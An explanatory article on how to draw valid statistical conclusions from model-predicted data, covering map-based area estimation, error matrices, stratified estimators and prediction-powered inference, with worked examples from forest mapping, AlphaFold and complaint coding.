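# Drawing valid scientific and policy conclusions from AI-generated measurements

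## Model outputs used as measurements

Scientists and government agencies increasingly use values that a machine-learning model predicted rather than values that someone measured. For example, a model may classify each patch of ground in a satellite image as forest or something else, or assign a code to an interview. A published dataset of such values is an AI-derived data product. Users analyze it much as they would survey data, by computing totals, tracking changes over the years, or running regressions. The standard formulas for these analyses treat each value as a measurement. But prediction errors can bias a total, a trend or an estimated effect, and the usual margins of error don't account for that bias.

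*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, traces one remedy to work on "double sampling" in the 1930s and 1940s. Statisticians recorded a cheap variable on many units and a costly one on a few, then used the smaller sample to improve what they learned from the larger one. Today the cheap variable often comes from a model whose training data and inner workings the user cannot inspect.

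### Where predictions have replaced measurements

National forest inventories traditionally rely on crews visiting plots on the ground. *Natural forests of the world* (Neumann, Raichuk et al., 2025) instead uses a neural network trained on satellite images to map the probability that each 10-metre square of land was natural forest in 2020. The map is intended as a baseline for the European Union's Deforestation Regulation, which aims to keep cocoa, coffee, soy and other goods off the EU market if they come from land deforested after 2020. Checked against 2,072 plots, the map was 92.2% accurate overall. In Africa it was 89% accurate but showed only about 70% of the natural forest, so counting its forest pixels would underestimate the forest's area there.

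In biology, model outputs began to stand in for measurements with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. A prediction takes hours, or seconds if the public database already holds it (Joosten and Agirre, 2022, *Whole-proteome structures shed new light on posttranslational modifications*). The database has more than 241 million entries, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, quickly began using these structures. Mass spectrometry had located tens of thousands of chemical changes that cells make to finished proteins, most of them of unknown function. Bludau, Willems and colleagues (2022), in *The structural context of posttranslational modifications at a proteome-wide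 scale*, mapped these changes onto predicted structures to see which fell in folded regions and which in disordered ones. Such a study combines the measured position of each change with a prediction of the shape around it.

The results then enter the literature as findings. A review, *Methods for studying the effects of phosphorylation patterns in proteins*, states that phosphorylation (the attachment of a phosphate group) happens mainly in disordered regions. It bases this partly on an AlphaFold-based estimate that roughly 65% of such events lie in regions with little structure. The estimate agrees with earlier observations and may well be right. But Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, argue that the predictions speed up experimental work and do not replace it. A percentage computed from millions of hypotheses needs some check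 on how often, and where, they fail.

The third case is text. Where a country does not register deaths reliably, interviewers ask caregivers how a person died, and a physician traditionally reads the account and assigns a cause. Language models now do this coding, and researchers then relate the assigned causes to other characteristics of the dead. Salerno and colleagues list it among fifty uses of predicted variables, from shipping containers counted in satellite photographs to race inferred from surnames, and note that analyses commonly mix predicted and observed values without marking which is which. Economists have taken up the practice too. *Estimation and Inference with AI-Generated Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture series given at the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers language models as measuring tools and the statistical problems they bring.

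### What a study is after, and how it can miss

A study's target quantity is the number it is meant to estimate, such as an area, an average, or the effect of a policy. A model's output may measure something slightly different. For the Brazilian Amazon, Global Forest Watch (2026) compared the University of Maryland's automated satellite data on forest loss with PRODES, Brazil's official monitoring system. Between 2024 and 2025, the Maryland data show a 41% fall in primary forest loss outside fires, while PRODES shows a 12% fall in deforestation. PRODES records only clear-cut areas above 6.25 hectares and runs from August to July, while the Maryland data follow the calendar year and include far smaller losses, including natural ones. Excluding the small patches from the Maryland data barely narrows the gap, since the fall is still 39%. Both percentages could be correct because they measure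 different quantities, and a more accurate map would not settle which quantity a minister should use. The choice matters because people draw policy lessons from such figures. The World Resources Institute, in *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026), took the Maryland data for the whole tropics as a sign that strong policies and enforcement can curb forest loss.

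Measuring the error in a model's outputs requires a trusted measurement, called a reference label, for some of the same units. The units that have both a label and a model output form the reference sample. Even trusted labels can be wrong. Neumann and colleagues' forest labels come from people looking at imagery, and in sparse savanna, which is at the edge of the definition of forest, it is hard to establish whether the map or the label is correct.

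How units are chosen for the reference sample matters as much as the quality of the labels. In a probability sample, such as Neumann and colleagues' plots, every unit in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so the sample can represent the whole population once the analyst adjusts for those chances. Plots that a team visited because they lay near a road are not a probability sample, and errors there may differ from those in the interior.

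Suppose an agency has several million written complaints and wants to know what share mention a billing error. The true share is 28%, but nobody knows this. Staff read 500 complaints drawn at random and find 27%. Another random 500 might have given 30%. Variance measures how much results differ from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as samples grow. Bias is the difference between the true share and the average result over many repeats of the study, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

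A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed so that a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%, would produce a range containing the true value. With 500 complaints, the interval extends about four percentage points on either side of the estimate. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value. If intervals labeled "95%" have 60% coverage, they miss the true value 40% of the time, rather than the 5% that readers expect.

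### Three ways to use the outputs

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes three options for a researcher with many model outputs and few reference labels: treat the outputs as data, use only the labels, or combine the two.

Treating model outputs as data is quick and cheap, and it gives a value for every unit. In the complaints example, 280 of every 1,000 complaints truly mention a billing error. A language model coding them misses 14 of these and wrongly flags 34 others, so the count is 300. It codes more than 95% of complaints correctly, but the estimate is still two percentage points too high. If the agency runs the model on 1,000 random complaints, the usual 95% interval contains the true 28% in about 72% of repeats. With 10,000 complaints, it contains the true value less than 1% of the time. The larger sample narrows the interval around the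 wrong value, 30%, which makes the result more misleading.

An analyst can avoid this by using only the reference labels. The 500 complaints that staff read give a valid estimate, provided they are a probability sample and the staff read them correctly, but the estimate is less precise. A margin of four points either side may be too wide to detect a change from last year, and a breakdown by region would leave only a handful of complaints in each region.

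To combine the two, the agency has the model code a very large number of complaints and uses the 500 to estimate the model's average error. On those 500, the model's estimate is about two points higher than the staff's, so the agency subtracts two points from the large-scale estimate. The uncertainty now comes mostly from the estimate of the model's error. Because the model is usually right, that error varies much less from complaint to complaint than the staff's codes do, and the interval shrinks to about two points either side. To get the same precision from labels alone, staff would have to read roughly four times as many complaints. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) extends this method to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that if the outputs account for half of the variation in the labels,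 a study needs about half as many labels.

Combining model predictions with true labels has its own risks. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 46,418 locations with known house prices. They hid most of the prices and tried to recover the relationship between price and local characteristics such as income. When they trained the prediction model partly on the same labels they used for the correction, the model seemed more accurate on those locations than it was elsewhere, so the correction was too small. In the worst setting, intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time for income and for night-time light, and they were less than half as wide as intervals based on the labels alone. Using separate data for training and correction restored coverage to around 90%.

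They also made expensive houses two to ten times as likely as others to be labeled, and every method then gave biased results, including the one that used only labels. The combined approach therefore works without an accurate model, but it needs a reference sample that represents the population, and researchers cannot fully test that from the data they have. Poor predictions do less harm: they can make the basic version of the method less precise than using labels alone, but later versions guard against this by giving weak predictions less weight. Without reference labels, only the first option is left, and Salerno and colleagues regard sound inference in that situation as an open problem.

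### Bias and understated variance

Salerno and colleagues argue that every problem caused by treating predictions as data comes down to bias or understated variance. This is close to a truism, since statisticians divide all error this way, but the distinction is useful because the two problems need different corrections. An analyst who understands where the missing uncertainty came from can widen the uncertainty interval to account for it. Correcting bias requires moving the interval's centre, and without reference labels the analyst usually can't tell which way to move it.

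In their account, bias has two sources. The first is that the model may have learned from too little data or from data unlike the population being studied. For example, models that minimise squared error tend to pull extreme values towards the middle, underestimating large values and overestimating small ones. More and better training data reduces this kind of error. The second source would remain even with unlimited data. Developers train a model to predict each individual value closely, and many different models can do that about equally well while distorting the relationship a particular study is about.

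Analyses that treat model predictions as observed data understate variance for two reasons. Predictions vary less than real outcomes because they leave out much of the variation that no model can predict. The model is also an estimate, and different training data would have produced somewhat different predictions.

An artificial example in the review separates the two faults. Salerno and colleagues constructed an outcome as the sum of ten unrelated inputs plus noise, then tried to recover the effect of the first input, which they had set to one. Using predictions from a model that saw only the first two inputs, they recovered roughly the right effect, but the interval was much too narrow because the predictions lacked most of the real variation in the outcome. Another model saw every input except the first. It predicted the outcome well, but the estimated effect of the first input was close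 to zero because the predictions contained no information about that input. The model's accuracy score would not have alerted a user to this problem.

Individual errors sometimes average out in a large population, as people who work with imperfect measures often argue. Had the complaints model missed 24 complaints and wrongly flagged 24, its total would have been right with the same accuracy. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a total is right, because it counts errors without regard to whether they cancel. Comparing groups is more demanding, because the net error must have the same direction and size in each group. Body mass index, which predicts body fat from height and weight, errs differently for men and women, though health researchers defend it by arguing that individual errors average out. When Salerno and colleagues replaced scanner measurements of body fat with the index, the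 estimated associations of obesity with age, sex and race changed in size and in some cases in direction.

Salerno and colleagues' study of voter turnout in Florida shows how little one can learn from the accuracy score. The state's voter file records each person's self-reported race. The researchers ignored this record, assigned everyone the most probable race given their surname, and estimated each group's turnout in the 2008 election. They then repeated the estimate with a prediction-powered inference (PPI) correction, as if they knew the true race of only 20% of voters.

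| Group | Accuracy of predicted race | True turnout | Turnout using predicted race | Turnout after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.1% | 74.88% | 73.92% | 74.86% |
| Black | 88.1% | 71.55% | 71.45% | 71.37% |
| Hispanic | 94.2% | 62.82% | 63.36% | 62.87% |
| Asian | 98.5% | 61.00% | 60.69% | 60.87% |
| Other | 96.1% | 63.84% | 62.13% | 63.27% |

The uncorrected estimate was furthest off for the "Other" group, by 1.7 percentage points, even though the surname method was 96% accurate for that group. The accuracy was probably high because the group is small. A method that rarely assigns anyone to it will be right about nearly everybody, and the surname method did scarcely better than guessing on a measure of how well surnames separate the group's members from other voters. The error was smallest for Black voters, where accuracy was 88%. The correction made that estimate slightly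 worse but improved the other four. A correction has its own sampling noise, which can outweigh the bias it removes when the uncorrected estimate is already within a tenth of a point.

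## Estimating areas and totals from a classified map

Researchers in remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from satellite and aircraft images, were dealing with biased totals decades before anyone coded text with a language model. They usually produce a classified map, which assigns each pixel (a small square of ground) one class, such as forest or cropland. The obvious way to estimate a country's forest area is pixel counting, which multiplies the number of forest pixels by the area of one pixel. This takes almost no effort and works for any boundary a user draws, but errors in the map carry over into the total.

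### Why missed and false detections rarely cancel

A commission error is land that the map wrongly assigns to a class, and an omission error is land in that class that the map labels as something else. Commission errors raise the class's pixel count and omission errors lower it, so the bias in the mapped area equals the commission area minus the omission area.

Sannier, Gallego and colleagues, in *Tree Cover Area Estimation in Europe* (2023), point out that no theorem guarantees that the area mapped as a class equals its true area, and that a map with ten times as many pixels can be just as biased. Their example is a map of forest, non-forest and change that is about 97% accurate. Scaled to a region of 100,000 square kilometres, the map shows 500 square kilometres of change, but the reference labels indicate 300.

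The problem is worst for rare classes. Czaplewski (1992) warned that if a map mistakes even a small percentage of a common cover type for a rare one, it can greatly overstate the rare type's area. Suppose clearings truly cover 1,000 of 100,000 hectares. A map that detects all of them but also wrongly labels 2% of the remaining land as cleared will show 2,980 hectares of clearing, nearly three times the true area, and still be 98% accurate. Deforestation is usually rare in this sense, as are most land changes that governments want to track.

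Map makers sometimes have good reason to leave errors unbalanced. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, a protocol from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work. They note that a map used to send officers to stop illegal deforestation should be conservative, showing few false clearings so that officers don't make wasted trips. Such a map will therefore understate the total area cleared. The protocol deliberately sets no accuracy level at which pixel counting becomes acceptable. That seems right, since accuracy does not show whether errors cancel.

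### The error matrix and the three accuracies

Suppose a map of 100,000 hectares shows 5,000 hectares (5%) as cleared of forest. Analysts draw 100 random points from the land mapped as cleared and 400 from the land mapped as uncleared, then examine each point in better imagery to assign a reference label. Of the 100 points mapped as cleared, 80 really are cleared. Of the 400 mapped as uncleared, 16 are cleared.

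An error matrix compares the map's classes with the reference classes. To fill it in, analysts multiply the area of each mapped class by the share of its sample units that belong to each reference class.

| | Reference: cleared | Reference: uncleared | Mapped area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as cleared | 4,000 ha (80 points) | 1,000 ha (20 points) | 5,000 ha |
| Mapped as uncleared | 3,800 ha (16 points) | 91,200 ha (384 points) | 95,000 ha |
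| Estimated true area | 7,800 ha | 92,200 ha | 100,000 ha |

Overall accuracy is the share of the total area that the map classifies correctly. Here it is 4,000 plus 91,200 hectares out of 100,000, or 95.2%. User's accuracy is the share of the land mapped as a class that belongs to that class. For clearings it is 80%, which is the figure that matters to someone visiting a mapped clearing. Producer's accuracy is the share of a class's true area that the map shows as that class. For clearings it is 4,000 out of 7,800 hectares, or 51%. Machine-learning papers call user's accuracy "precision" and producer's accuracy "recall".

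The map omits nearly half of the clearing, yet its overall accuracy is 95.2% because most of the region is uncleared and easy to classify correctly. A map with no clearings at all would score 92.2%. User's and producer's accuracy do reveal the imbalance between omitted and falsely mapped clearing. When producer's accuracy is well below user's, as it is here, the pixel count underestimates the cleared area.

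These figures are right only if the matrix holds areas rather than counts of sample points. The analysts in the example deliberately took many points from the small cleared class, so the raw counts overrepresent it. Using those counts would give a producer's accuracy of 80 out of 96, or 83%, and clearings would seem to cover 19% of the region. This is why Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014) tell analysts to report the matrix as shares of area. Their *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* is perhaps the most widely used set of guidelines in the field.

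The difference can be large. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to map coffee, oil palm, fruit trees and other tree crops across the continent. It estimated producer's accuracy for tree crops at 95% from the sample counts, but 66% after weighting by area. The area-weighted overall accuracy was 99.6%.

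### The stratified estimator

The bottom row of the error matrix already contains a better estimate of the cleared area than the pixel count. Statisticians call it the stratified estimator. Strata are parts of the population that do not overlap and together cover all of it. In the example, the two strata are the land mapped as cleared and the land mapped as uncleared. The estimated share of the region that is cleared is

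p = Σ Wₕ pₕ

where Wₕ is the share of the map's area in stratum h, and pₕ is the share of that stratum's sample points that are cleared according to their reference labels. This gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.078, or 7,800 hectares. The same answer comes from starting with the pixel count of 5,000 hectares, taking away 1,000 of commission error and adding 3,800 of omission error.

The standard error measures how much this estimate typically varies from one random sample to another:

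SE(p) = √[ Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / (nₕ − 1) ]

Here nₕ is the number of sample points in stratum h. The product pₕ(1 − pₕ) is largest when half the stratum is cleared and zero when every point in it has the same label. The formula squares each stratum's weight, so uncertainty about a large stratum matters far more than the same uncertainty about a small one.

In the example, the land mapped as cleared contributes 0.05² × 0.16 / 99, or about 0.000004, to the sum. The land mapped as uncleared contributes 0.95² × 0.0384 / 399, or about 0.000087. The square root of the total is 0.0095, which is about 950 hectares. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 7,800 hectares plus or minus about 1,870, or roughly 5,930 to 9,670 hectares. The 5,000 hectares from pixel counting is well below this range.

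Tyukavina and colleagues advise against calling such a figure an "error-adjusted" area, as researchers used to, because the term suggests that the estimate is a corrected version of the map. Every pₕ comes from the reference labels, and the map supplies only the weights. An analyst could estimate the area without a map, using 500 points drawn at random from the whole region, but the margin would be about 2,350 hectares instead of 1,870. So even a map that omits half the clearings makes the estimate more precise. A worse map would widen the interval but would not bias the estimate.

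This is design-based inference, in which the estimate is valid because the analysts drew the points at random with known probabilities. The labels must be considerably more accurate than the map, and Olofsson and colleagues add that the sample must be separate from the data used to train the classifier. Using the map to define the strata does not violate this requirement.

Often the sample exists before the map does. A national forest inventory, for example, may have permanent plots on a regular grid. An analyst can still sort those plots by the class that a new map gives them and apply the formula for p, which is then called the post-stratified estimator. The designer of a stratified sample chooses how many points each class gets, but with post-stratification those counts depend on where the existing plots fall. If 500 points were spread evenly over the example region, about 25 would land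 on mapped clearings. The margin for the cleared area would hardly change, at about 1,860 hectares, but the margin for the user's accuracy of clearings would double from 8 percentage points to 16. An advantage of post-stratification is that an analyst can sort the same plots by a forest map to estimate forest and by a crop map to estimate crops.

Both estimators suit yes-or-no classes. When the labels are continuous, such as the percentage of a plot under trees, Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, reports that a regression estimator is usually more precise. It combines the relationship between map values and reference labels in the sample with the map's average over the whole region. The simpler difference estimator subtracts the map's average error from its overall average, as prediction-powered inference does for a mean.

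In data for Gabon that Sannier and colleagues reproduce, adding a good map to a reference sample made the estimate of forest cover much more precise. For 2010, the sample alone put forest cover at 85.3% of the country, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. A regression estimator that combined the sample with the map gave 85.6%, with a standard error of only 0.25 points. The map's pixel count was 86.1%, so its bias was about half a point, which is smaller than the sample's standard error. Someone who couldn't combine the two might reasonably have preferred the pixel count, but nobody could have known its bias was that small without the sample. The pixel count did much worse on change. It put net forest loss between 1990 and 2010 at 0.20% of the country, while the combined estimate was 0.43%, with a standard error of 0.12 points.

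### Omissions in the large stratum

In the clearing example, the land mapped as uncleared accounts for about 96% of the variance, although it contains 400 of the 500 points and only 16 of those turned out to be cleared. Each of the 400 points represents 237.5 hectares, compared with 50 hectares for each point in the mapped clearings. If 20 of the 400 points had been cleared instead of 16, the estimate would have been 950 hectares higher.

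Moving points between the two strata barely reduces the margin of error. The textbook rule, Neyman allocation, assigns points to each stratum in proportion to its area times the standard deviation of its labels. Here it would put about 49 points in the mapped clearings and 451 elsewhere, which reduces the margin only from 1,870 to about 1,810 hectares. It would also make user's accuracy less certain, so Olofsson and colleagues suggest a compromise, with 50 to 100 points in each rare class and the rest divided among the common classes by area. A poor allocation reduces precision but does not cause bias.

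Splitting the large stratum helps more. Classifiers tend to miss clearing near the clearings they detect, for instance along the edges, and seldom miss it in the middle of intact forest. Survey designers can therefore draw a buffer around the mapped clearings and treat it as a separate stratum. Suppose the buffer covers 10,000 hectares of the example region. The analysts put 200 points in it and find 68 cleared, then put 200 in the remaining 85,000 hectares and find one cleared. With the original 100 points in the mapped clearings, the estimate is 7,825 hectares, almost the same as before, but the margin is about 1,130 hectares. Without the buffer, they would have needed around 2.7 times as many points for the same margin. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for people who make maps from Earth observation (EO) data, also reports that buffer strata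 can substantially improve estimates.

The estimate for the remote stratum is still weak. In the buffer example, that single cleared point represents 425 hectares. If the analysts had found none, the formula would have given the stratum a variance of zero, as if it were certain that none of its 85,000 hectares had been cleared.

Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem on a continental scale. They placed buffers around the mapped tree crops, from 300 metres wide in Brazil to 2 kilometres in countries with smaller samples. The buffers worked as intended. Of the 580 plots inside them, 46 held tree crops that the map had omitted, compared with 4 of the 1,732 plots farther away. But the land farther away covers 1.8 billion hectares. If the plots there were spread evenly, each would represent about a million hectares, and the four omissions would add about four million hectares to the mapped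 total of 8.7 million.

They estimated areas only for countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5% of the land, so that a few plots would not determine the result. In those countries, the total rose from 7.87 million hectares by pixel counting to 9.91 million, plus or minus 2.08 million. The interval just includes the pixel count, so the evidence that the map understates the area is fairly strong but not overwhelming. For the other countries, they multiplied the mapped area by the ratio of these two totals, 1.26, which brought the total for the continent to 10.99 million hectares. This assumes that the map's errors balance in the same way where tree crops are rare. It is a reasonable stopgap, but the random sample no longer guarantees the result.

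### From Card to the CEOS protocol

None of this mathematics is new. Olofsson traces the stratified estimator to William Cochran's textbook on survey sampling, and its use with satellite maps to Card (1982), *Using known map category marginal frequencies to improve estimates*. A map maker knows exactly how much of the map each class occupies. Card showed how to use those known areas to improve estimates from a sample, whether the analyst drew it at random from the whole map or separately within each class.

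For the next three decades, most researchers used reference samples to assess the accuracy of maps but still estimated areas by counting pixels. Olofsson and others examined the land-change articles that two leading remote sensing journals published between 2005 and 2010, and found that all but a few ignored the bias and uncertainty in their area estimates. The CEOS group's first protocol for validating land cover maps, from 2006, did not cover area estimation either.

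Climate policy gave people a reason to care how areas are estimated. Countries that report on their forests under the United Nations climate convention are supposed to give estimates that neither overstate nor understate the truth, as far as can be judged, and to state the uncertainty. A pixel count can't meet either condition. In 2014, Olofsson and colleagues gathered the methods into one set of recommendations, which include estimating the area of each class from the reference labels of a probability sample and reporting a confidence interval.

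In one worked example, a hypothetical map showed 18,000 hectares of deforestation, while the sample gave an estimate of 21,158 hectares, plus or minus 6,158. The example describes the map as underestimating deforestation by 3,158 hectares. But the interval contains the mapped figure, so chance in the choice of sample points could account for the whole difference. The sample hasn't shown the map to be wrong, and the reason to publish the sample-based figure in such a case is that it comes with a sound margin of error.

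After what he called a quick glance at recent articles, Olofsson wrote in 2025 that such estimates seemed to have become fairly established. The CEOS protocol, whose current version dates from November 2025, now states explicitly that the area of a land cover class should come from the reference sample and not from counting map pixels. Tyukavina and colleagues also rule out using the uncertainty scores that many classifiers produce, for example from the agreement among repeated runs of the model, as a margin of error for a pixel count. Those scores reflect how consistently the model reproduces its training data.

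Under this rule, the agency in the clearing example would publish 7,800 hectares next to a map whose clearings add up to 5,000. Users can't tell from the estimate which pixels are wrong, and anyone who adds up the pixels in one district is relying on pixel counting again. One remedy is to adjust the map until it agrees with the estimate. Most classifiers give each pixel a probability, and the map maker can choose the cutoff for "cleared" at which the pixel count equals 7,800 hectares. Tyukavina and colleagues describe several studies that did this, but they caution that it balances the errors only over the area used for matching. Within a district, the count may still be far off. A reliable district total requires reference labels from that district, or a model that uses data from elsewhere and depends on additional assumptions.

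### Dryland forests: definition and error

Even a sample-based estimate can disagree sharply with other figures, and map error may explain only part of the gap. In 2017 Bastin, Berrahmouni and colleagues, in *The extent of forest in dryland biomes*, reported 467 million hectares of previously unreported forest, enough to raise the world's known forest cover by at least 9%. They had 239 people examine a sample of 213,795 half-hectare plots across the world's drylands, mostly in images sharp enough to show single tree crowns.

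They reported two totals from the same plots. Trees covered more than 10% of the ground on 1,327 million hectares, but only 1,079 million hectares met the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) definition of forest. That definition excludes land used mainly for farming or towns and includes land where the trees are temporarily gone but should grow back. The difference of about 250 million hectares comes entirely from the definitions.

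Bastin and colleagues compared these totals with an earlier FAO survey and two global maps made from Landsat satellite images, one by Matthew Hansen and colleagues and the other by Joseph Sexton and colleagues. Later that year, in *Comment on "The extent of forest in dryland biomes"*, Schepaschenko, Fritz and colleagues (2017) proposed a different benchmark, a forest map calibrated to the FAO's national statistics.

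| Source | What it measures | Year | Method | Million hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen map | Tree cover of at least 10% | 2000 | Pixel count | 900 |
| Sexton map | Tree cover of at least 10% | 2010 | Pixel count | 949 |
| Bastin and colleagues | Tree cover of at least 10% | 2015 | Sample, very sharp images | 1,327 |
| FAO survey, without Russia | Forest | 2005 | Sample, Landsat images | 450 |
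| Bastin and colleagues, without Russia | Forest | 2015 | Sample, very sharp images | 917 |
| Map calibrated to FAO statistics | Forest | not stated | Calibrated map | 809 |
| Bastin and colleagues | Forest | 2015 | Sample, very sharp images | 1,079 |

The fairest test of the maps uses the same definition of tree cover as the sample. With the same 10% threshold and the same boundary for drylands, the sample gives 427 million hectares more tree cover than the Hansen map, or 47% more. The map is 15 years older, but real growth on that scale is hard to believe, since Bastin and colleagues compare the gap to the whole area of moist tropical forest in Amazonia. Most of the gap is probably omission error, because a Landsat pixel in dry, open woodland mixes tree crowns with shadow and bare soil. The disagreement is starkest for African woodland with at least 40% tree cover, where the sample gives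 151 million hectares, the Hansen map 18 million and the Sexton map 2 million. The maps also show tree cover in north-east Brazil and South Sudan that the sample does not, perhaps because wet meadows look like forest in satellite images, but these false detections were far too small to offset the omissions.

Comparing the Hansen map's 900 million hectares of tree cover with the 1,079 million hectares of forest, without accounting for the different definitions, gives a gap of only 179 million hectares, less than half of the actual disagreement.

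The headline figure of 467 million hectares is the difference between 917 million and the FAO survey's 450 million. That survey also used a sample, so pixel counting can't explain the gap. Its interpreters worked from Landsat images, in which scattered trees are hard to see, and random sampling doesn't correct wrong labels. Schepaschenko and colleagues objected that Bastin's team had called such images too coarse for dry forest and then used them as the benchmark. Compared with the calibrated map, the newly found forest is only 270 million hectares, almost half of it in Africa. Schepaschenko's team attributes the African gap to poor ground data and to countries' differing definitions of forest, so even this smaller figure reflects differences in definition as well as error.

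A separate *Comment on 'The extent of forest in dryland biomes'* (2017) disputes the boundary of the drylands, arguing that the study relied on an outdated definition, placed many plots in humid ecosystems and left out important dry forests. If so, the 1,079 million hectares could be an accurate estimate for the wrong region, and better imagery would not help. The labels were also in doubt. Schepaschenko and colleagues re-examined 370 of the plots and disagreed with the original forest or non-forest label on 14% of them, while the published margin of error was 3.5%.

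## Prediction-powered inference

The stratified estimator suits a map that assigns every pixel to a class. Other studies have model outputs for only part of a population, or estimate a median or a regression coefficient instead of a total. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) handles all of these cases with one kind of correction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. The rectifier uses the reference sample to estimate how far prediction errors have shifted the answer.

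### Estimating a mean

In the billing complaints example, the agency's language model codes 100,000 complaints chosen at random and flags 30,000 of them, so its average output is 0.30. Staff read a separate random sample of 500 and flag 135, or 27%. The model flags 145 of the same 500, or 29%, because it wrongly flags 17 complaints and misses 7.

For a mean, the rectifier is the average prediction error in the reference sample. A wrong flag counts as +1 and a miss as −1, so the rectifier is (17 − 7) / 500 = 0.02. Subtracting it from the average output gives 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. Write f for the model's output, Y for the reference label, N for the number of outputs and n for the number of labels. The estimate is then

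(average of f over the N units) − (average of f − Y over the n labeled units)

The PPI estimate of 28% is one percentage point higher than the staff's 27%. Writing 0.28 as 0.27 + (0.30 − 0.29) shows why. The model flags 30% of complaints overall but only 29% of the 500, which suggests that the 500 happened to include slightly too few billing complaints, so PPI raises the staff's figure to compensate. The model's tendency to flag too many complaints has no effect, because it raises the 0.30 and the 0.29 alike.

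The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √[σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N]

where σ²(f − Y) is the variance of the prediction errors and σ²(f) is the variance of the outputs. In the example these are 0.0476 and 0.21, so the margin is 1.9 percentage points. An interval based on labels alone replaces everything under the square root with σ²(Y)/n, the variance of the labels divided by their number. That variance is about 0.20, and the margin is 3.9 points. Almost all the uncertainty that remains under PPI comes from the 500 labels, so coding more complaints would hardly help. If the model had coded only 5,000, though, the margin would be 2.3 points.

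PPI is unbiased however poor the model is. Over many repeats of the study, the average output has a mean of E[f], the model's true average, and the rectifier has a mean of E[f] − E[Y], where E[Y] is the true mean. Subtracting the rectifier from the average output therefore gives an estimate with a mean of E[Y]. If a model flagged every complaint, its average output would be 1 and the rectifier would be 0.73, so the estimate would be 0.27, the same as the staff found without the model.

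PPI can be unbiased and still be less precise than using labels alone. If the model flipped a coin for each complaint, the estimate would still be right on average, but the random errors would widen its margin to 5.9 points, compared with 3.9 from labels alone. Song and colleagues find that when outputs far outnumber labels, PPI is more precise than labels alone only if the variance of the outputs is less than twice their covariance with the labels. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero for the coin.

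The guarantee also requires the labeled complaints to represent the same population as the 100,000. Otherwise, the errors in one set are a poor guide to the errors in the other. The model must not have learned from the 500 labels. Every complaint must include all the information the model uses, and the same version of the model must code both sets. Finally, the interval assumes that n is large enough for averages to follow a bell curve, although Angelopoulos and colleagues derive other intervals that don't need this assumption.

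### Medians and regression coefficients

The same idea extends to other target quantities because many of them are the value at which some average equals zero. The mean, for example, is the number θ at which the average of θ − Y is zero. Medians and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions satisfy similar equations. PPI computes the average from the model's outputs, then uses the reference sample to estimate how much that average would change if labels replaced the outputs. The confidence interval contains every θ for which the corrected average is close enough to zero.

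Suppose a satellite model predicts the height of the trees on a million forest plots, and crews have measured 400 plots chosen at random. An analyst wants to know whether the median height could be 20 metres. Of the million predicted heights, 46% are 20 metres or less. Among the 400 measured plots, 53% of the true heights and 48% of the predicted heights are 20 metres or less, so the analyst adds five points to the 46%, and the corrected share is 51%. If the margin of error is three points, a share of 50% is plausible, so the confidence interval for the median includes 20 metres. The analyst then repeats the calculation for 19 metres, 21 metres and so on. The correction differs from one height to the next, and a model whose errors average zero can still need a large correction.

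For a linear regression, the procedure consists of two regressions. Suppose a researcher wants to relate forest loss to distance from a road. She regresses predicted loss on distance across all the plots, regresses the prediction error (predicted minus actual loss) on distance in the reference sample, and subtracts the second slope from the first. If the model misses more clearing in remote places, the errors vary with distance, and the subtraction removes their effect on the slope. If the errors are unrelated to distance, the second slope is close to zero, and a constant average error does not bias the estimated slope.

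### How many labels the method saves

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PPI on datasets in which every unit had a label. They hid most of the labels, applied each method, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. They also calculated how many labels each method needed to establish a particular finding at the 95% level.

| Data | Finding | Labels needed with PPI | Labels needed without PPI | Saving |
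|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon forest, from satellite images | Some forest was lost between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Protein structures, from AlphaFold | Chemically modified positions are likelier to lie in disordered regions | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| Galaxy images | More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Yeast gene expression | The median expression level is above 5 | 764 | 900 | 15% |

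In every case, treating the outputs as data gave an interval that missed the true value. The AlphaFold example uses data from Bludau and colleagues' study of protein modifications. The modifications were linked to disordered regions, but the uncorrected predictions made the link look considerably stronger than it was. With labels alone, the interval was often too wide to show whether the link was positive or negative.

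The savings vary widely, and a sophisticated model does not guarantee a large one. The gene-expression predictions came from a then state-of-the-art neural network, but they reduced the number of labels needed by only 15%. The savings were 16% in an analysis of health insurance and 37% in an analysis of income.

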